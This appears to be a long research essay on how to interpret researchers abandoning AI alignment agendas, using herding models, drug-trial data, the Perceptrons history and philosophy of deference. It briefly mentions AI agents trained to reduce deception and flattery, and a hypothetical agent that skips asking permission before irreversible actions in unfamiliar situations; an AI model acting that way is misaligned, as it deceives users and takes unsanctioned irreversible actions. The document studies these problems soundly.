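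The third researcher in the example is close to these borderlines. After two exits, there is a 2/3 chance that her good signal is wrong, or odds of exactly 2 to 1. A typical person in her place might stay or leave by Weizsäcker's estimate, but would probably leave by the later one.

This stubbornness makes long runs of exits somewhat more informative. Suppose 40% of later researchers with good signals stay despite the first two exits. Each further exit then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and ten exits in total have a combined ratio of about 15, which is well above 4 but far below 1,024.

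But people can also follow too readily. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018), some participants had better signals than the people they were watching. They still went against their own signals too often when a few of those people all made the opposite choice. This hurt their results so much that they would have done better without seeing anyone else's choices. A researcher who knows an agenda well might make the same mistake when several less experienced colleagues leave.

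Observers can also forget that the people they watch have been watching each other. In *Rational and Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin analyse what happens if everyone assumes that each earlier decision reflects only that person's own information. Because every imitator repeats the first few signals, people then give those signals far too much weight and can become completely confident of something false. An outsider who made this assumption about the ten exits would use the ratio of 1,024 and almost rule out the agenda.

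In an experiment by Andrew Schotter and colleagues, participants were more willing to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy the predecessor's action, although the two should have been equally informative. A team that leaves an agenda and recommends that others do less of it may therefore have more influence than one that leaves quietly.

### Has this happened in alignment?

Three researchers have described something that sounds like herding. Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical work on agency MIRI used to fund, has argued that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. She thinks this was a mistake, because MIRI failed partly for reasons of its own. In her view, it was poorly organised and insular, and it paid too little attention to established subjects such as learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She still thinks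 it made important progress.

Kosoy runs her own programme in the same tradition and would like more mathematicians to join it, so she has some incentive to blame its lack of staff on other people's overreaction. But she knows MIRI and the research very well. She mostly kept her criticisms to herself while MIRI was paying her, although it never asked her to. So anyone who gave up on agent foundations during that time could take MIRI's pessimism into account, but not her reasons for discounting it.

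The pattern Kosoy describes resembles the cascade that begins when a founder leaves first. It would be a true cascade only if the people who followed had encouraging information of their own and set it aside. A student who knew nothing about agent foundations and took MIRI's word for it was deferring, and no information was lost. Kosoy doesn't say how many of the people she has in mind were like that student.

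In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso complains that people who tell him SAEs don't work are implying he should work on something else. He thinks opinion turned when Google DeepMind announced its decision. He also attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring. If he is right, some people may have followed the same team both into the agenda and out of it.

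His own account also contains the rival explanation, that researchers may have lost interest because of problems with SAEs they already knew about, regardless of what DeepMind did. Before DeepMind's announcement, a group led by Lee Sharkey had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and begun to break down a network's weights instead of its activations. Other researchers had found that SAEs seemed to work as well on random networks as on trained ones, and SAEs still left about a fifth of the variation in a model's activations unexplained.

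Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is more worried about newcomers. When the DeepMind team decided in December 2025 to stop aiming for a complete understanding of neural networks, he replied that "everyone sure seems to have given up", though he said the team wasn't his main target. MIRI's leaders, Paul Christiano and a few others had once hoped for a fundamental science of intelligence, and those who abandoned that hope at least knew what they were abandoning. Ngo feared that the next generation would give it up before understanding what it was.

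Cascade theory gives some support to this fear. Suppose a newcomer could spend a year learning enough about an agenda to form her own view, which would be right two times in three. If two researchers like her have already left, she would leave after that year whatever she concluded, so the year can't improve her decision and it is rational to skip it. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes this as a second kind of externality. When people can learn from others, they have less reason to gather information themselves, so eventually nobody may be left who could notice that the first two were wrong.

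Ngo suspected that his generation had learned to judge research by its likely impact, and that people who do so rarely attempt deep science. He didn't claim that researchers were simply copying each other. One reply to his comment was that many researchers have never believed that safety requires a deep theory of intelligence. They expect a series of modest measures to reduce the risk substantially, which is how most progress elsewhere has happened. People who always thought this haven't given up on anything, so their choice of practical work isn't evidence of a cascade.

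### Herding or shared evidence?

People who respond separately to the same evidence can leave an agenda around the same time without influencing each other. For SAEs, the shared evidence was the run of disappointing experiments. For agent foundations, it was mostly the speed of AI progress. These decisions aren't independent, since a flaw in the shared evidence would mislead everyone, but each person has at least considered that evidence.

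The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| What to look at | If people followed others out | If people responded to shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They leave after a well-known proponent does, even if nothing new has come out | They leave after new results or events, even if no well-known proponent has left |
| Who leaves | Those who heard about the departure, whether or not they know the evidence | Those who know the evidence, whether or not they heard about the departure |
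| Similar agendas to which the evidence doesn't apply | They lose people too | They keep their people |
| A modest new result in the agenda's favour | It brings many people back | It brings back few |

We can't tell from timing whether people left SAE research because of DeepMind's decision or its experiments, since DeepMind announced both together. It would be more useful to know how many people started or dropped SAE projects after the earlier negative results but before the team had said anything.

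The best comparison for agent foundations would be with mathematical agendas that are equally slow but unconnected to MIRI. If short timelines drove people away, those agendas should have lost applicants and grant proposals at about the same rate as agent foundations. If people were following MIRI, agent foundations should have lost them much faster, particularly in the months after MIRI's announcements.

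These figures would show what people did, but not what they believed. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed this problem by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. This helps because two people can make the same choice even though one ignored her own signal and the other's signal agreed with the crowd. Someone could ask alignment researchers every few months how likely they think an agenda is to succeed, and how likely they would think it was if they judged only by their own work. In a cascade, people would leave even though their own work was going well.

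A randomised survey could measure the effect of a departure more directly if the participants hadn't yet heard the news. One group would read the published results with the team's name and decision removed, a second would read only that the team had left, and a third would read both. In the earlier SAE example, the third group should average about 11%, so an average near 3% would suggest that they were counting the results twice.

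Researchers who have the same evidence as the proponent can still reasonably give the decision to leave some weight. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues) gave participants public data and let some of them also see what others had chosen. The choices contained no information that wasn't in the data, but the participants who could see and imitate them picked the best option more often. Reading data correctly is hard, and other people's decisions can help someone who has misread it.

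A third explanation is that people left because the agenda no longer offered them a living. When an agenda's main employer or funder leaves, the jobs, mentors and collaborators may go too. The last row of the table helps to distinguish this from a cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that when people conform because of rewards or penalties, their conformity becomes harder to break as more people join, whereas a cascade remains easy to break.

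Shared evidence probably explains more of the move away from SAEs than herding does. Researchers had plenty to read, much of it from outside DeepMind. Some of the best-informed people also kept working on SAEs, including Anthropic's researchers, who had their own experience of the method. In a full cascade, they would have left too. But DeepMind's announcement may still have swayed people who had never trained an SAE and didn't read the experiments.

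Herding is more plausible for agent foundations, because MIRI gave outsiders little to judge for themselves and some of them misread its 2020 announcement. Yet the field hasn't behaved like a fragile cascade since then, because new mathematics from MIRI's former team has attracted only a few people. This suggests that short timelines and a shortage of paid positions keep researchers away at least as much as MIRI's example does, although many who left may not have heard of the new work.

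## How reliable have such departures been as signals?

It is too early to say whether the people who left agent foundations or SAE research were right. Measuring how reliable such departures are would require a long list of abandoned alignment agendas and a settled answer, for each one, on whether more work would have been worthwhile. Alignment is too young for that, since few of its agendas have clearly succeeded or failed, and debate, which Barnes left in 2021, was producing new theorems by 2025. Some older fields have records that answer parts of the question.

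### When a competitor's drug fails

Drug companies keep some of the best records of abandoned projects, because they have to register their trials publicly and usually announce when they give up on a drug. A phase II trial is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about 16% of the drugs that enter one reach the American market.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used these records to follow 6,183 drugs through phase II between 1997 and 2014. He counted each disease a drug was meant to treat as a separate project, which gave him 10,639 projects. He then looked at what companies did in the two quarters after a competitor's project failed:

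| What the failed project had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies stopped their own project |
|---|---|
| The disease and the biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Only the mechanism | Up 17% |
| Only the disease | No clear change |

Companies stopped only 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so the 109% increase raises that rate to about 2.5%. Roughly 95% of even the most similar projects continued through the next two quarters.

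The second company's drug might have failed on its own at about the same time. To check, Krieger repeated the analysis on projects so early in their trials that they probably had no results yet, and found much the same effect. Companies also responded less when they had more information. For projects already in phase III, the last stage of trials, they showed no measurable response to a failure in phase II, even when the two drugs used the same mechanism to treat the same disease.

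Companies' reactions also depended on how many competitors were still testing the same mechanism. When a drug with that mechanism failed against a different disease, companies with few remaining competitors became about 85% more likely to stop testing. Companies with many hardly reacted, perhaps because they expected more results soon or were reassured that others were continuing.

In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocked the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's result as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of a third IDO drug.

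Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, companies would have stopped 129 fewer projects, or about 5% of the total, and would have spent over $2 billion more on trials. But he can't say whether stopping was wise, because nobody finished the trials, and some of those drugs may have worked. The same problem arises whenever people abandon research, because they don't do the work that would have shown whether they were wrong to stop.

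The study is therefore better evidence about how widely a signal should be applied than about how often it is right. If alignment researchers followed the same pattern, the failure of MIRI's alternative to gradient descent would mainly worry people trying to build another one, and would hardly affect those pursuing the same goal by a different method.

### What does not carry over from drugs to alignment

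A company that drops a drug has usually compared it with a placebo or an existing treatment, and companies most often say they dropped a drug because it didn't work well enough or wasn't safe. A founder may leave an alignment agenda without having run any comparable test. Krieger's figures show how people respond to a failure, but a departure is often only weak evidence that an agenda has failed.

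Alignment agendas are also harder to group by similarity than drugs are. Pharmacologists can list the molecule each drug acts on and what the drug does to it. Nobody has a similar catalogue for alignment, and two agendas with the same name may rest on different assumptions. Outsiders could easily apply bad news about one agenda too widely, as some did with MIRI's 2020 announcement.

Krieger could attribute later companies' exits to earlier failures because little besides trial results is likely to make several companies abandon the same kind of drug at once. Alignment researchers, however, all learn about a powerful new AI model on the same day. If that news led five of them to leave an agenda that month, Krieger's method would wrongly attribute the other four departures to the first.

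Drug companies and alignment researchers also have different incentives. When a competitor drops out, the remaining companies can expect a larger share of the market. In markets with few competitors, companies became less likely to stop developing their own drug after a rival drug with a different mechanism failed. An alignment researcher usually gains no similar advantage when a colleague leaves.

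Finally, Alzheimer's disease will be much the same in ten years, so a drug that fails against it now will probably fail then. But an alignment method has to work on AI systems that change every few months, so its failure or success on today's systems may be weak evidence of how it will do on later ones.

### When a leading scientist dies

An agenda might shrink after its founder leaves either because people learn something about it from the departure or because it has lost its leader. A founder's early death also removes the leader, but it is no evidence that the research was going badly.

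Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, each made up of the papers closest in topic to an article one of them wrote late in their career. They compared these with 31,142 subfields in which a similar scientist was still alive.

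After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the average subfield didn't shrink. Its total output rose by about 5%, although that increase could be due to chance.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions, but used more recent ideas from other areas and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work. Many of their papers were influential. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 38% among the most-cited 1% of all articles, but didn't rise in the least-cited quarter.

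The scientists don't seem to have kept newcomers out deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the main American funder, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in her own field. Output from people outside her circle rose by 13% after the death of one of the more highly cited scientists, compared with about 4% after the death of a less cited one.

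When a founder leaves an alignment agenda and her former collaborators drift away over the next few years, an outsider shouldn't treat the drift as confirmation that the agenda was bad. Some of it would probably have happened even if she had died still believing in the agenda. If newcomers then do well, the problem may have been her team's approach rather than the question it was working on.

The newcomers in this kind of revival didn't publish more overall, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

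Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small research teams, such as pure mathematics. Many alignment agendas resemble those fields. In a small agenda, the founder's collaborators might write 80% of the papers, in which case the percentage changes they found would mean a drop in output of about 15%. A living founder can also take her collaborators with her or discourage newcomers from joining. Agent foundations has gained few newcomers since MIRI's team left.

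### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

The best-known case of people abandoning a field too soon comes from AI. In the late 1950s, with money from the US Office of Naval Research, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network of simplified neurons that learned from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks can't do. According to the usual story, the book ended research on neural networks for more than a decade.

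The simplest of these limits takes only a few lines to prove. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold t. To output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on, it needs each weight to be greater than t, but their sum must not be. It must also output "no" when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. But two numbers that are each greater than a non-negative t always add up to more than t, so no choice of weights works.

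A second layer removes this limit. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another whether both are, and a third can combine their outputs. But researchers struggled to train networks with more than one layer, and Minsky and Papert expected, without a proof, that adding layers would be fruitless. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure.

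For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was in trouble well before the book. Two of the main groups working on neural networks, Bernard Widrow's and one at the Stanford Research Institute, had already given up on them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had much more money than the Navy's office, had chosen symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Funding for American science had also been growing more slowly since about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results.

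Rosenblatt himself never gave up. He was still working on a machine called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak, when he died in a boating accident in 1971. An outsider might have taken the end of his work as a sign that even he had lost hope.

The verdict against neural networks grew firmer as symbolic AI became established. In 1976 its founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. But such hypotheses were absent partly because funders and researchers had turned away from neural networks, the main competitor. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read *Perceptrons* as showing that neural networks couldn't progress because that reading helped to legitimise symbolic AI. Papert (1988) said the book had shown much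 less than that.

Neural networks returned in the late 1980s, once researchers had back-propagation, a good method for training several layers. Their greatest successes came after 2010, and *Neurons spike back* (2018), a history of the two approaches, stresses that researchers then had enormous amounts of data and much more computing power.

It was a mistake to conclude that neural networks could never succeed, but Widrow and the SRI group may have been right to leave when they did. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy's office, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s because the technology to build it properly didn't exist. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that the chips would have been too expensive. If Yovits and the commenter are right, the departures were good evidence that neural networks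 would not succeed within ten years, and a funder who wanted results in that time lost little by leaving.

That defence isn't complete, because a better training method might have arrived earlier if more people had been looking for it.

### Why famous revivals are a biased sample

Olazaran explains that a controversy especially interests sociologists when the losing side returns years later and reopens it. That is a good reason to study neural networks, but it also means he chose the case partly because the field recovered. Other people who tell such stories tend to choose their cases the same way.

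The effect on a reader can be large. Suppose 5 of 100 abandoned lines of research later succeed, and historians write about 4 of those 5 and 2 of the other 95. Someone who reads all six histories would think that two thirds of abandoned research later succeeds, when the true figure is 5%.

Funders see more of the research lines that never recover. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research for decades, told Olazaran he had often heard researchers ask for "one more year" and another million dollars. Historians have not written about most of those projects.

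In Alzheimer's research, for example, several companies developed BACE inhibitors, which block an enzyme the body uses to make amyloid plaques, the deposits that build up in patients' brains. The idea was reasonable and the companies were serious, but the drugs failed one after another. Krieger notes that Biogen's elenbecestat failed in the autumn of 2019, and no BACE inhibitor has become an approved treatment.

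The record is also biased in the other direction. A line of research that would have worked but that nobody returned to looks exactly like a hopeless one. Counting revivals therefore misses some mistaken departures, and reading about famous revivals makes such mistakes seem more common than they are. An outsider can't use either method to estimate how often departures are mistaken.

### Why a verdict of intractability ages

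A researcher who calls an agenda intractable usually means that people can't solve its problems with the tools they have or expect to have soon. If the tools improve enough, a judgment that was correct at the time may no longer hold.

The earlier example of a founder's departure can be extended to show this. The outsider began with a 30% probability that five more years of work would be enough. She can divide the remaining 70% into a 40% chance that the agenda needs about ten times as much work and a 30% chance that it can't succeed at all. As before, the founder has a 28% chance of leaving if five years would be enough, and a 73% chance otherwise. His departure changes her estimates as follows:

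| | Before he leaves | After he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Five more years are enough | 30% | 14% |
| It needs ten times as much work | 40% | 49% |
| It can't succeed | 30% | 37% |

Some years later, AI systems allow a team of the same size to do ten times as much research in five years. The agenda is now tractable in both of the first two cases, so her estimate should be 14% + 49%, or 63%. It would have been 70% if the founder had never left and she had learned nothing else. His departure more than halved her estimate when research was slow, but it makes little difference now because it was mostly evidence about how quickly the work could be done.

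How reliable a departure is as a signal depends on why the proponent left. If a founder left after proving that the agenda's central assumption is false, better tools won't change that conclusion.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. A project might need 40 more years, half for proofs and experiments and half for working out what to prove or test. If AI makes the proofs and experiments ten times faster but doesn't affect the rest, the project still needs 22 years. Since the same progress also leaves less time before advanced AI arrives, the project's chance of finishing in time could fall. And if AI speeds up every other agenda too, one of those may still be a better use of the founder's time.

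### Has AI reopened a dropped alignment agenda?

AI systems can now do research that recently needed specialists. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes an early test in which mathematicians asked AI systems to prove ten small theorems from the mathematicians' own unpublished papers. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five, and Google DeepMind's proved five or six. AI systems have since gone much further.

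Even so, there seems to be no clear case yet of alignment researchers returning to an agenda they had dropped because AI could now do the work. Research on debate revived because people had a new idea for the debate rules. Nick Cammarata's AI-assisted return to studying single neurons is a closer example, but others had never entirely stopped studying them.

The most thorough experiment concerns a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced before it closed, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

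(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the score is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people had spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier research and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues argue that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. That kind of shortage leads researchers to drop an agenda.

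Both models in the experiment were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. The field also had not dropped the problem when the OpenAI team closed, and Jan Leike, who had led that team, co-authored the experiment. So the agents showed that they could make fast progress on a well-defined measure, but not that they could rescue an agenda its proponents had given up on.

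*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives more evidence of the same kind. Its AI agents developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception and flattery, one at a time. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. But each researcher had at most eight hours and one attempt, so they couldn't learn from failed experiments as the agents could. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. If that holds more widely, someone who uses AI to reopen an old agenda may get less help than expected from its founder's plans.

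Each of these problems has a score that agents can try to raise. Many abandoned agendas have no such score, and agent foundations is an extreme case. In *Agent foundations*, a researcher in the area describes the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. The research is supposed to describe real agents, and a theorem can be valid without doing so. Much of MIRI's 2024 verdict would therefore still hold if faster proofs were the only change.

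Researchers could test what AI can do for an old agenda by trying it on the agenda's records. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes giving agents the notes, meeting records and code from completed research projects, and comparing how well they and people continue the work. The same could be done with abandoned projects, such as MIRI's research from 2017 to 2020, if their owners shared the files. If the agents got stuck where the founders did, the founders' verdict would look more secure, but if they got further, outsiders would have a reason to reconsider it.

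## What should an outsider do after a departure?

There is no record of how often people are right to leave alignment agendas, so an outsider has to judge each departure individually. She must decide what to believe about the agenda and whether to work on it or fund it. She might think an agenda will probably fail and still pay two people to pursue it, or think it will probably succeed but choose not to support it because it already has plenty of money.

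### The case for deferring

People sensibly defer to weather forecasters. If a forecaster knows everything you know about the weather and gives rain a 60% chance, you should too. But suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should then believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. He calls an adviser you treat this way a guru, and writes the rule as

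P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim in question and X is whatever you know that the adviser doesn't.

Suppose an outsider trusts the judgement of a founder who left his agenda in 2023. She should ask how tractable he would think it is if he knew how much research AI systems can now do, rather than just adopt the estimate he gave when he left.

Complete deference is rarely justified, since even a good forecaster would lose your trust by predicting a rain of eggplants. For ordinary advisers, Elga proposes that you estimate, before working through the question, how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree. If you then do disagree, you should be that confident that you are right. Suppose an outsider thinks a founder would be right in four out of five such disagreements. She studies his agenda for a weekend and decides it will work, but he has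 concluded that it won't. She should be 80% confident that he is right, however good her own argument seems.

Elga defends this with the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and initially think they are equally good at it. If one were 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed, she would eventually become sure she was the better judge, without learning any race's result.

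The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that she may already have considered her friend's reasons and found them unconvincing. This objection has some force when all the reasons have been stated. After a departure they seldom have been, because a founder may have doubts that he can't yet put into words.

Elga's rule is less demanding when a disagreement is part of a larger one. Two friends who disagree about abortion have usually disagreed about souls and rights as well, so neither expects the other to be right about the next moral question. Someone who has long thought MIRI's leaders wrong about what experiments on present systems can teach us may likewise give less weight to their pessimism about an agenda. The danger is that she will form these doubts only after hearing a conclusion she dislikes.

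### Choosing among experts who disagree

Well-informed people often disagree about a departure, as MIRI's leaders and its agent foundations team did. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts:

- the arguments they give
- how many other experts agree with each
- their credentials and what people who know the field think of them
- their interests and biases
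- their track records

A novice can't check most of an expert's premises, but she can notice that one side answers every objection and the other never does. She can also find out who funds each expert. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence about which experts to trust. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Claims that an agenda is intractable can seldom be checked this way, but forecasts about AI can. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews old papers and mailing-list posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and concludes that his earlier confident beliefs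 about technology turned out to be wrong. This is a reason to discount his timelines more than his opinion of agent foundations.

Counting heads is riskier. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his opinion. In general, if a founder has left and a colleague then leaves too, the second departure multiplies the odds on intractability by

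P(colleague leaves | founder left, intractable) / P(colleague leaves | founder left, tractable)

If a second researcher would follow the first out 80% of the time whether or not the agenda is tractable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her departure adds no evidence. The same is true if the figure is 40% in both cases. If she would follow him 80% of the time when the agenda is intractable and 40% of the time when it is tractable, the ratio is 2. So her departure can be evidence even if her judgement isn't fully independent of his. She might have run her own experiments, or heard his reasons, looked hard for a flaw and failed to find one.

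*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, because even an obedient follower can provide evidence if she chose her leader well. Suppose a researcher has worked closely with two founders of an agenda, one of whom has left. If she sides with the one who left, her choice may be evidence of which founder is usually right.

### The case for forming one's own view

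An outsider who defers still has to judge whom to trust. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* points out that deferring to good forecasters means valuing their track record, while deferring to the heads of AI companies means valuing inside information. Its author once considered, half jokingly, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning his career around whichever forecaster he rolled.

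Opinions taken from others also go out of date. If a founder changes his mind, people who heard his old view third-hand may keep repeating it for months. A person who acts on her own understanding finds out sooner where it is wrong.

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), written for effective altruists, Buck Shlegeris worried that people who only defer never practise the kind of thinking that makes anyone worth deferring to. But he also thought it healthy for people to act on arguments they haven't fully checked, as long as they know which steps they haven't checked. He compared this to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will assume that step and check the rest.

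An outsider might believe that an agenda is too slow because it needs ten more years of work, powerful AI will arrive in five, and nobody will find a way to speed up the work. She can examine the five-year forecast herself, but she has only the founder's word for the ten years, so she can mark that estimate as unverified. If AI systems start to do the experiments much faster, she will know which of the three assumptions to reconsider.

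Richard Ngo replied to Shlegeris that people who have spent longer in a community tend to have better opinions, except on questions where the whole community is wrong. On those questions, he said, their opinions are worse and nobody notices. An outsider should therefore try to also consult someone outside the founder's circle.

An outsider can't investigate everything. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends respecting how demanding it is to truly doubt something important. A reasonable compromise is to investigate only the step that would change her decision and take the others on trust.

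### Why people should report two estimates

Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends keeping track of two beliefs. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people hold their opinions, though you can still consider their reasons if you know them. Your all-things-considered belief is what you believe after also considering who believes what and how trustworthy they are. According to *independent impression*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists, Gregory Lewis had separately distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered".

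The distinction matters most when people ask each other for advice. Suppose three researchers have each studied an agenda and given it a 50% chance. When its founder leaves, each applies a likelihood ratio of 4 against it and lowers their estimate to 20%. A newcomer who also started at 50% then asks all three for their estimates. If she treats each answer as a separate ratio of 4, she will multiply them to get 64 and conclude that the agenda has less than a 2% chance.

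If each researcher had said "50% based on my own work, 20% now that he has left", she would have known that their work had given them no reason for pessimism. She would then have counted the departure once and ended at 20%, as they did.

### Why a field may want someone to stay

Even if everybody agrees that an agenda has become less promising, it doesn't follow that everybody should leave. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They all think X-ray photographs are more likely than model-building to reveal it, so they all take photographs. But only model-building would have worked. Each chemist chose the method that looked better, but the group would have done better if a few of them had built models.

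Kitcher gives an example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no available force could move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from this, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence he had.

In one version of Kitcher's model, a method pursued by n researchers succeeds with probability

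p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. If k is 0.2, one researcher achieves 18% of what the method could ever offer, five achieve 63%, and ten achieve 86%. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can succeed. The best number of people to put on the more promising method is then

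(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the size of the field. If this comes to more than N, everybody should work on that method.

Suppose agenda A has a p of 50%. An outsider gives agenda B 30% before its founder leaves and 14% afterwards. With k at 0.2, the best divisions are:

| Researchers in the field | Best division before he leaves | Best division after he leaves | Chance of success after he leaves | The same if everyone joins A |
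|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 on A, 9 on B | 13 on A, 7 on B | 57% | 49% |
| 5 | 4 on A, 1 on B | 5 on A, 0 on B | 32% | 32% |

In the larger field, the outsider's estimate of B has more than halved, but only two of the 20 researchers should move from B to A. The 14th person on A would add less than the seventh person on B, because A is already close to the most it can achieve.

Kitcher hoped that ambition might spread researchers across methods without anyone planning it, since a person who joins a neglected method shares the credit with fewer people if it works. He showed that this can produce nearly the best division of researchers when a method's chance of success rises quickly with extra staff. In this example it rises too slowly. If each researcher maximised her own chance of credit, 19 would work on A and one on B, so a funder who wants seven people on B will have to pay for them.

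### When the field is small and time is short

The bottom row of the table shows that Kitcher's argument does not defend every abandoned agenda. With only five researchers, A is so far from its limit that all five should work on it. In this example, the field needs at least eight people before one should work on B.

A shorter deadline has the same effect as a smaller field. If powerful AI arrives in a quarter of the expected time, each researcher can do only a quarter of the work, so k falls from 0.2 to 0.05. A field of 20 can then do only what five could have done in the expected time, so all 20 should work on A.

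Some methods also need a critical mass. In a second version of Kitcher's model, the first few researchers achieve very little, later ones achieve much more, and the last few add little. If B needs ten people to reach its full potential, one person working alone achieves about 3% of it. Kitcher found that when even the whole field is too small to reach one method's full potential, everyone should work on the more promising method. Paying one loyal researcher to continue such an agenda produces very little research, although she might preserve its notes and code for others.

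Alignment has about 70 agendas, so funders can't protect them all. The case for keeping people on a particular agenda is strongest if few others are working on it, if a handful of people could make real progress, and if its main rival already has nearly all the staff it can use.

### When everyone sees the same bad result

A field can also abandon a good method because it shares discouraging news too efficiently. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that this bacterium is the main cause of ulcers, and received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

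Zollman (2007) studied this kind of mistake with computer simulations. Simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing how often each succeeds. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to them, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A method that nobody uses produces no new results, so a run of bad luck can make the group abandon it permanently. Groups were more likely to settle on the better method when their members saw fewer of each other's results, because some members hadn't seen the poor results and kept using it, but these groups also took longer to decide.

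In a later version of the model, stubborn scientists protected their groups in the same way, by continuing to use a method that had disappointed others. When the scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed, many groups never agreed.

This doesn't mean founders should keep quiet about bad results. In that later version, one method succeeded 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, so it was very hard to tell which was better. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sharing less helps only with problems this hard, and warned against recommending it to real scientists. Zollman (2025) himself says the field has found no simple relationship between who talks to whom and what a group comes to believe.

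Keeping a few people on the method has the same benefit as secrecy and does less harm. But it shouldn't go on forever. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that a field also suffers if it is slow to agree on a successful theory. To guard against this, a funder can decide in advance when to review the results.

### A procedure, applied to one departure

Suppose a founder and four colleagues have spent three years training AI agents to ask permission before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting a company's records. An outsider gives them a 30% chance of producing a method developers can use within five more years. Then the founder leaves to test AI models for a government. He publishes his results, which show that the agents asked permission in 95% of situations like those in their training, but in only 30% of unfamiliar ones. She could work through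 the news like this:

1. What did he drop? He gave up on teaching agents by example. Other ways of preventing irreversible actions, such as ordinary software that blocks them, are unaffected.
2. Which claim is at issue? He thinks a much wider range of examples might work but would take eight years to produce, and he expects powerful AI in four. His claim is therefore that the agenda can't work in time. If she has her own timelines, she should use them.
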